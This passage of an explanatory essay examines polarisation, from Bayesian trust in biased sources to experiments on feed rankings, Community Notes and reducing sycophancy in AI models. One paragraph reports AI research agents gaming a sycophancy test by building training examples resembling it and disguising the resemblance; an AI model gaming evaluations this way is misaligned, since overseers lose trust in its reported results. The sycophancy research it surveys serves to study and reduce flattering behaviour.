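| Reliable | 90% | 10% | 31% |
| Against trams whatever the facts | 95% | 85% | 78% |
| More often wrong than right | 40% | 60% | 86% |

All three answers follow from Bayes' rule. If she thinks the paper is more often wrong than right, each story makes her more confident in the tram. Ten such stories would raise her confidence above 99 percent if she treated them as separate pieces of evidence. The Republicans in Bail and colleagues' experiment who moved right after following a liberal account might have reasoned this way, but nobody tested that.

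Disagreement can also reduce trust. Suppose she thinks the paper is equally likely to be reliable or to print an anti-tram story regardless of the facts. After reading the story, her confidence in the tram falls from 80 to 70 percent, but her confidence that the paper is reliable falls from 50 to 21 percent, so its next story will change her view less.

Regina Rini defends a version of this distrust in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017). She argues that it can be reasonable to give more credit to what people in your own party tell you. Political news involves judgements about what is important and what is fair, and people who share your values are, as far as you can tell, better at making them. This is plausible when you are judging whether a scandal matters, but less so when you are judging whether it happened, since sharing someone's values doesn't make them good at checking facts.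 Rini accepts that false stories spread through this trust, and thinks the remedy lies more with institutions than with individuals. She suggests, for example, that platforms could track how often users share false stories.

Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall modelled how this kind of distrust affects a whole community in *Scientific Polarization* (2018). In their version of Zollman's model, the new method is better, and scientists give less weight to a colleague's results the further apart their opinions are. If they ignore anyone more than 50 points away, a doctor who is 20 percent confident in the new method will learn from a colleague at 60 percent but not from one at 90. She won't test the new method herself, because she thinks it is worse. Once everyone who does test it is nearly certain that it works, she will ignore all the evidence that could correct her. In their simulations,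 stronger distrust led to more polarisation and left fewer scientists with the right answer.

The doctor's rule makes some sense, since people who get one thing badly wrong may be careless about others. But she judges her colleagues by their answers to the question she is trying to settle, which makes her close to Kripke's dogmatist. She would do better to check how accurate they have been on questions she already knows the answers to.

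#### Why exposure isn't enough

Nguyen argues that echo chambers can turn this distrust into a defence against any criticism. For example, a leader might tell followers that the mainstream media will attack him because he speaks the truth. When it does, his prediction has come true, so followers have a reason to trust him more. A follower who reasons carefully from what she has learned may therefore end up more committed than one who reasons carelessly.

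For the same reason, Nguyen thinks that exposure alone can't free people from an echo chamber. They would need to drop their learned ranking of sources and start again by giving everyone the same initial trust. This is a social version of Descartes' plan to suspend all his old opinions. Few people will do it because of an argument, since they would first have to trust whoever made it. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, who grew up as a rising figure in the American white nationalist movement. Black left the movement after a Jewish fellow student invited Black to a series of Friday dinners, and came to trust the people at the table before accepting what they thought about race. One case can't show how often this works, but it fits the arithmetic of the tram example, where changing the reader's opinion of the newspaper matters more than giving her another story.

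### Arguments you know to be misleading

Jeremy Fantl defends closed-mindedness more directly in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He thinks you can sometimes know that an argument is misleading even if every step seems convincing and you can't find the flaw. Being open-minded towards the argument would mean being willing to lower your confidence because you can't find the flaw. Fantl says you shouldn't be willing to do that if you know the argument is misleading.

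Kelly accepts that ignoring dissent is reasonable in a few cases. Zeno of Elea had clever arguments that nothing moves, and his contemporaries were right to reject them long before anyone had the mathematics to explain the mistake. Fantl thinks beginners are often in this position. A clever speaker can easily produce an argument that a beginner can't answer, so the beginner's failure to answer it is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

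This is right within limits, which a numerical example can show. Suppose two people are each 99 percent sure that a conclusion is false, and each looks for a flaw in an argument for it. A beginner who would miss a flaw 90 percent of the time, and finds none, should raise her confidence in the conclusion only from 1 to 1.1 percent. An expert who would miss a flaw only 5 percent of the time, and also finds none, should raise hers from 1 to about 17 percent. Fantl's advice therefore suits beginners with well-supported beliefs, but it is poor advice for the experts those beginners rely on.

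Biro's distinction also creates a problem for Fantl. People who believe the Earth is flat think they know it, so they can follow his advice as easily as anyone else. Fantl can correctly answer that the advice doesn't apply to them because they don't know it. But this won't help them, because they can't tell that they don't know it. To use his advice safely, a person would need some check on her own certainty, such as whether informed people who don't share her politics agree with her.

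You can also refuse to be persuaded and still listen. Mill thought that people need to hear objections even to their true beliefs to understand those beliefs. Fantl worries that listening with a closed mind is often deceptive, because the speaker may think he has a chance of persuading you, but you can avoid deceiving him by telling him that he doesn't.

### Which dissenters to seek out

These arguments make it hard to infer from polarisation alone that anyone has been irrational. Two camps may have examined different studies, remembered different reasons or trusted different people, and each may have responded fairly well to the evidence it had. But someone who learns that one of these processes shaped her beliefs usually has a reason to be less sure of them. Kelly's view seems more convincing than Dorst's on this point.

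They also affect how people should carry out a duty to seek dissent. In the tram example, one story from the paper the reader considers reliable should move her as far as about twenty from the paper she considers biased. If she wants to learn whether she is wrong, she would do better to find one opponent she has reason to trust than to read more from opponents she doesn't trust. That opponent might share her values but not her conclusion, or might have criticised his own side when the facts went against it.

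This advice could become another excuse, since a person in an echo chamber may honestly believe that no opponent deserves her trust. So she also has to test her distrust now and then, preferably on something she can check for herself. If a newspaper she considers dishonest has reported accurately on her town council for a year, she has less reason to dismiss what it prints about the tram.

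## Whether feeds and assistants can be designed to reduce polarisation

When a company changes its ranking or its assistant, it affects everyone who uses the product, including people who would ignore advice to seek out trustworthy opponents. Researchers have tested such changes to feeds over several months, and the effects on polarisation were small but probably real. There are many proposals for assistants, but most tests measure only what the model writes, not whether users think differently afterwards.

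### Five alternative rankings

The largest test is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Three of its five rankings came from a competition with expert judges. The researchers chose the other two themselves, and both use software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for the experiment.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation | User experience |
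|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as curiosity, compassion or reasoning | −0.015 SD | −0.025 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD* | −0.016 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat | −0.020 SD | −0.064 SD* |
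| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 SD | −0.010 SD |
| Add News | Added news from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044 SD* | −0.068 SD* |
| All five together | | −0.027 SD* | −0.038 SD* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

All five estimates point towards less affective polarisation, but only two rankings had a clear effect individually. The differences between the rankings could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that adding news works better than Diverse Approval.

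The fall of 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap is less certain than the result for the whole index. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 degrees to, just barely, no change. People seemed to warm towards the other party and cool towards their own by similarly small amounts, though neither change was statistically significant by itself. Cooling towards one's own party counts as depolarisation on this measure, but it is probably not what most people want from a better feed.

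Several other outcomes did not detectably change:

- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about how far the other party supports violence
- empathy with the other party
- wellbeing
- knowledge of recent news, even among people whose feeds had extra news

Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The study had ten planned main outcomes, and with that many tests one or two can look significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, the polarisation result would no longer be significant, but the drop in user experience probably still would be.

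The user experience index was based on whether people said they had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the drop. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often gloomy and that posts contradicting people's preconceptions can be unpleasant. Both rankings also added posts from accounts that users didn't follow, but so did Diverse Approval, which had no clear effect on user experience.

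#### Time spent on the platforms

Overall, the new rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. These changes are larger than they sound, because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 2 on Reddit and 3 on X in the browser where the extension worked.

The figure for X needs some caution because it is the same as the figure for the two Jigsaw rankings alone, while a simple average of all five rankings gives a rise of only about 0.13 minutes. Four of the rankings seemed to increase time on X, but Diverse Approval cut it by half a minute. It is therefore safer to conclude that some rankings can reduce polarisation without reducing time on X than that bridging content generally increases use.

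Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the most attractive option for a platform. It lowered affective polarisation and had no clear effect on user experience. It raised time on X but reduced time on Facebook. The drop in polarisation fits Piccardi and colleagues' finding that people feel warmer towards the other party when hostile posts move down their feeds.

#### How far the result might grow

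Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect from changing a whole platform, and participants spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day on the altered feeds. The last survey came three to four months after the new rankings started, and 3,739 people answered it.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* goes further and calls the effects of such a change permanent and "potentially compounding". The experiment can't support that claim, because it shows only a small difference after several months of use, and nobody checked whether the difference lasted once the extension stopped working. Some of the research team are now building feeds for Bluesky and other apps that share its technology, which should make longer tests possible.

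### How Community Notes finds agreement

Diverse Approval relied on a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would value, which the researchers did not systematically check. Community Notes, a system on X, uses real people's ratings instead. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

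Wojcik and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the system. It is a form of matrix factorisation, which means explaining a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each note. The predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n* is

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generously the user rates, fᵤ is the user's viewpoint, and fₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The note's general helpfulness, iₙ, is the approval that remains after accounting for these. In the original version, X showed a note if iₙ reached about 0.40.

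The software chooses the numbers that best predict the existing ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. The viewpoint score comes to represent whatever division explains most of the disagreement, which on X is mostly the political one. The software also penalises large values, more heavily for helpfulness scores than for viewpoint scores, so a note gets little credit for being helpful if raters' politics can explain its popularity.

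Suppose 80 supporters of Party A and 20 supporters of Party B rate two notes on a post about crime. One note mocks the Party B politician who wrote it, and the other links to the official figures. Let A's supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and B's supporters −1, with μ at 0.30 and everyone equally generous. Ignoring the penalties, the results are:

| Note | Party A finds it helpful | Party B finds it helpful | Average rating | Viewpoint score | Helpfulness score |
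|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks the politician | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Links to official figures | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

The mocking note would win a simple vote because Party A has more raters. The formula attributes that popularity to the note's appeal to one side, so the note stays hidden and the one with the official figures appears. A party can't get its notes shown just by recruiting more volunteers who vote the same way.

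Community Notes on X reduce the spread of the posts they correct. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that after a note appeared, a post got about 46 percent fewer reposts than it would have without one. But most reposts happen before a note appears, so the reduction over a post's life was only about 12 percent. X had also published fewer than one in ten of the notes people submitted, according to a 2025 report by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas.

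This is probably partly because a note needs agreement from both camps. When they disagree about almost everything to do with a subject, few notes can satisfy both, so the system shows the fewest notes on the most divisive subjects. These results also concern the spread of misleading posts, and don't show that reading a note makes anyone like the other party more.

### Feeds without profiling

The European Union lets users opt out of personalised recommendations on very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 of its Digital Services Act requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

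In October 2025 a Dutch court ruled against Meta after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed not based on profiling, but the apps kept switching them back to the personalised one. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to save each user's choice.

The evidence gives little reason to expect that offering a non-personalised feed, as Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires, will reduce polarisation among existing users. The experiments on Meta's platforms and X found no detectable change in affective polarisation when people moved from a ranked feed to a chronological one. The option might matter more for new users, because on X the ranked feed shifted the opinions of people who switched it on. But Article 38 only requires platforms to offer the option, and most people keep the default.

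An unprofiled feed doesn't have to be chronological either. A platform could show everyone the most popular posts nationwide, which might be angrier than what many people see now. It could also show everyone the posts with the broadest approval across political camps, since that ranking needs no information about the reader. It is harder to say whether the law would treat estimating the raters' viewpoints as profiling. The right to an unprofiled feed is easier to defend as a way to give people control over their data than as a way to reduce polarisation.

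### The cost of hiding toxic posts

If hostile posts make people dislike the other party, a platform might hide them. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects users in a study of 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a desktop computer. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments from some participants if the software predicted that at least about a third of readers would call the text toxic.

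An index of their anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 SD compared with the control groups, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12.1 percentage points. On the separate questionnaires, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by 1.0 out of 27. Symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the main survey.

The researchers also hid random posts in the feeds of another group, whose mental health did not change, so hiding posts in general can't explain the result. They think the cause is social. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers than from celebrities and institutions. The harm was close to zero among people who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics rather than friends. Most of the toxic political posts that the extension removed came from the user's own side, so the filter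 also hid what friends and allies were arguing about.

This surprising result comes from one fairly small experiment, and other researchers need to repeat it. It also doesn't apply equally to every way of reducing hostility. When Stray and colleagues moved toxic posts down the feed without removing any, wellbeing did not detectably change. They used a different questionnaire, so the comparison is rough, but people may miss posts less if they can still scroll to them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or moderating friends more lightly than influencers.

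### Making assistants less agreeable

There is much more evidence on whether remedies for sycophancy change what an assistant writes than on whether they change what users believe. Researchers can measure changes in an assistant's writing across thousands of automated conversations, but measuring changes in users' beliefs requires an experiment with people.

#### Training

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for better training methods. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. For sycophancy, they tried to stop a small Qwen model from agreeing when a user stated a mistaken belief. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

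Almost all the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The best ones also improved its score on a test the agents had not seen, and the improvement carried over to a larger model. But much of the sycophancy remained. In two runs the researchers used to study the system, the best method closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

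High scores on a sycophancy test can also be misleading. One agent proposed building training examples that resembled the test and varying the wording to make the resemblance easier to defend. The researchers found cheating of various kinds in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 methods and excluded those cases. A company in a hurry might do the same thing less deliberately, and end up with a model that resists the errors in the test but still flatters people about their politics.

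Companies may also need to address sycophancy earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models after each major training stage and found that sycophancy was usually well established before people rated the models' answers, the stage usually blamed for it. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that user feedback can still make it worse. But if the pattern also holds for commercial models, changing the ratings will leave much of the problem in place, and companies will have to choose their earlier training text more carefully.

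*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can make models worse at changing their answers when they should. For example, an assistant should correct its answer when a user points out that it has misread a table. A good test therefore has to include both users who are right and users who are wrong, and reward the model for telling them apart.

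#### Instructions and questions

Simpler remedies leave the model unchanged. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on why people choose agreeable AI, describes a Georgia Institute of Technology simulation reported in the news in October 2026. In the simulation, telling the chatbot not to simply agree cut the number of replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8 percent. That is a large change from a single instruction, but the simulation measured only the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show whether a deluded person would have believed them.

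The way users phrase their messages also affects how sycophantic a chatbot is. In *Ask don't tell*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues compared questions with statements. According to the Associated Press (2026), they found that a chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. "Rent control ruins cities" would become "Does rent control ruin cities?" An assistant could do this automatically. The same report mentions research at Johns Hopkins University in which more emphatic users got more sycophantic answers. If that holds for politics, people with the firmest opinions may be getting the most agreement.

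#### Tests of even-handedness

Developers have also published tests of political balance. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on the same subject from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays defending the Democrats' and the Republicans' approaches to healthcare. A language model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. Companies have since replaced these models. Anthropic designed the test itself but published the method so that others could check it.

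A high score on such a test doesn't rule out sycophancy. An assistant that writes a glowing essay for users on either side would treat both sides equally, but each user would still read only one side. How often an answer acknowledges opposing arguments is more relevant to polarisation, so it is useful to have that figure alongside the even-handedness score. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46 percent of cases and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent, although both scored about 95 percent for even-handedness.

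### Remedies that reach users' opinions

No experiment has shown that any of these remedies moves opposed users closer together, though some indirect evidence suggests they might. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, a heavily sycophantic assistant left people further apart than an ordinary one did, and people converged more when they heard a larger share of opposing arguments. But these results don't show what would happen if companies made ordinary assistants less agreeable.

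The obvious remedy to test is an assistant that presents the best opposing case. When researchers told chatbots to question people's political views, those views became slightly less extreme, and people became less certain of them. A less confrontational assistant would answer the user's question first, then give an informed opponent's strongest reply and say which facts that opponent would dispute.

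Users can already ask an assistant for the opposing case. They may be more receptive to objections they requested, but the people who ask are probably more open-minded to begin with. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding the opposing case to a random half of all political answers, whether or not the user had asked for it.

#### Mediation between people

An assistant can also help people who disagree to deal with each other. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups in Britain discussed questions about subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage in four steps:

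1. Each person privately wrote an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose the one with the broadest support.
3. Members read the statement and wrote criticisms.
4. The system produced a revised statement that took the criticisms into account.

Participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The research involved more than 5,000 people in total, which makes it stronger evidence about opinions than most tests of assistants.

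The machine differs from an ordinary assistant mainly in having to satisfy a whole group rather than one user. An ordinary assistant can please its user by agreeing with her, but a group statement fails if it pleases only half of the members, so agreeing with one side doesn't help the machine. Community Notes rewards broad approval for much the same reason.

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments read each other's views only through the machine's statements, and the machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. It is also unclear how long the agreement lasts. It may fade, as the effects of the weekend of discussion in Dallas on policy opinions mostly did within a year.

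Another kind of mediation tries to make arguments more civil without changing opinions. Argyle and colleagues (2023) had an assistant suggest more considerate wording to people arguing about gun control in an online chat. The conversations improved and people became more willing to respect the other side's right to its views, but their opinions on guns did not change. This may be enough if the problem is hostility rather than disagreement.

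Later projects have been larger. In 2025 the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, invited residents to propose ideas for its future and vote on each other's. Nearly 8,000 people took part, and Jigsaw's AI tools summarised where they agreed. Most of the ideas had broad support. This was a consultation without a control group, so it shows that AI can help by finding existing agreement, but not that it can create agreement.

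### Whether people want to hear objections

A company has little reason to offer an assistant that its customers dislike. Lee reports an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them or an ordinary one. People liked the agreeable chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more detailed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

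People also tend to see chatbots that challenge their politics as biased, and may leave or stop listening, so constant disagreement is a poor remedy. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want more flattery than ordinary assistants already provide, so companies may have some room to reduce it. Feeds designed to reduce polarisation may also put users off, since Challenging Stereotypes and Add News both made people's experience worse.

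Objections may be easier to accept if the assistant keeps a friendly tone. LaMontagne describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that distinguishes verbal sycophancy, such as praise and reassurance, from numerical sycophancy, in which the assistant moves its answer towards the user's belief. The researchers plan to show people different levels of both kinds and see how their decisions change, but they don't have results yet. If praise does little to make opinions more extreme, as Rathje and colleagues found, an assistant could be as kind as users like and still tell them what the other side knows.

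### False balance

An assistant that always presents two sides will sometimes mislead people. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism and gets three arguments for each answer, she may conclude that doctors are evenly divided. Her opinion would move towards the middle, and a study that measured only how extreme people's opinions are would count this as an improvement.

Bridging has a similar weakness. It measures approval from both camps, not accuracy, so one camp can block a true correction by refusing to accept it. For example, a third note on the post about crime might be correct but embarrass Party B. If 95 percent of Party A's supporters and 25 percent of Party B's find it helpful, its helpfulness score, calculated as in the earlier example, is 0.30, and it stays hidden.

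Designers can avoid much of this by having an assistant report the evidence and the level of expert agreement on questions of fact, and give each side's best reasons on questions of value. The two kinds of question are often hard to separate, and partisans will disagree about which is which, but if the assistant explains why it treats a question as settled, they at least have specific reasons to dispute. Feeds have less of this problem when they promote civility, since a civil post can support either side.

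### Steering people for their own good

Many people would object to a company adjusting their feelings about political parties, even in a direction they approve of. Adults are entitled to dislike a party, and sometimes they have good reason to. The software that ranks morally outraged posts lower can't distinguish justified outrage from unjustified outrage. Applied to nineteenth-century writing, it would presumably have ranked much of what abolitionists wrote lower. A company that has learned to make people feel warmer towards their opponents could also use the same skills to make them like a particular candidate less.

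Companies are already steering people. X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions to the right, and any order of posts will favour something. Some influence is therefore unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that a company may choose whichever influence it thinks best.

A better reply is to limit the aim. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it or enforce agreement, so they measured hostility, empathy and support for violence. Someone can oppose a party's policies as firmly as before without wanting to threaten its voters. But the researchers' rankings still required political judgements, such as choosing the 95 news outlets and deciding which posts challenge a stereotype, and people who distrust the researchers would have chosen differently.

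Disclosure makes such choices easier to challenge. A platform could publish what its ranking rewards and how it tested the effects, and an assistant's developer could do the same for its training. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers, told LaMontagne that developers reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy. A remedy can still work when people know about it, since chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people knew that the AI was trying to persuade them. A notice that says only "this is an AI" is much less useful, and it didn't protect people from flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

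Companies can also let users choose. For example, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team is building feeds for Bluesky that people can try, compare with others and leave, so nobody could fairly call this manipulation. But the people who pick a bridging feed are likely to be the ones who need it least, and someone who wants an assistant to agree with everything can choose that too.

A reasonable compromise is to make the less polarising version the default, explain it and let people switch it off. Few people change a default, so this leaves the company with more power than it may seem to.
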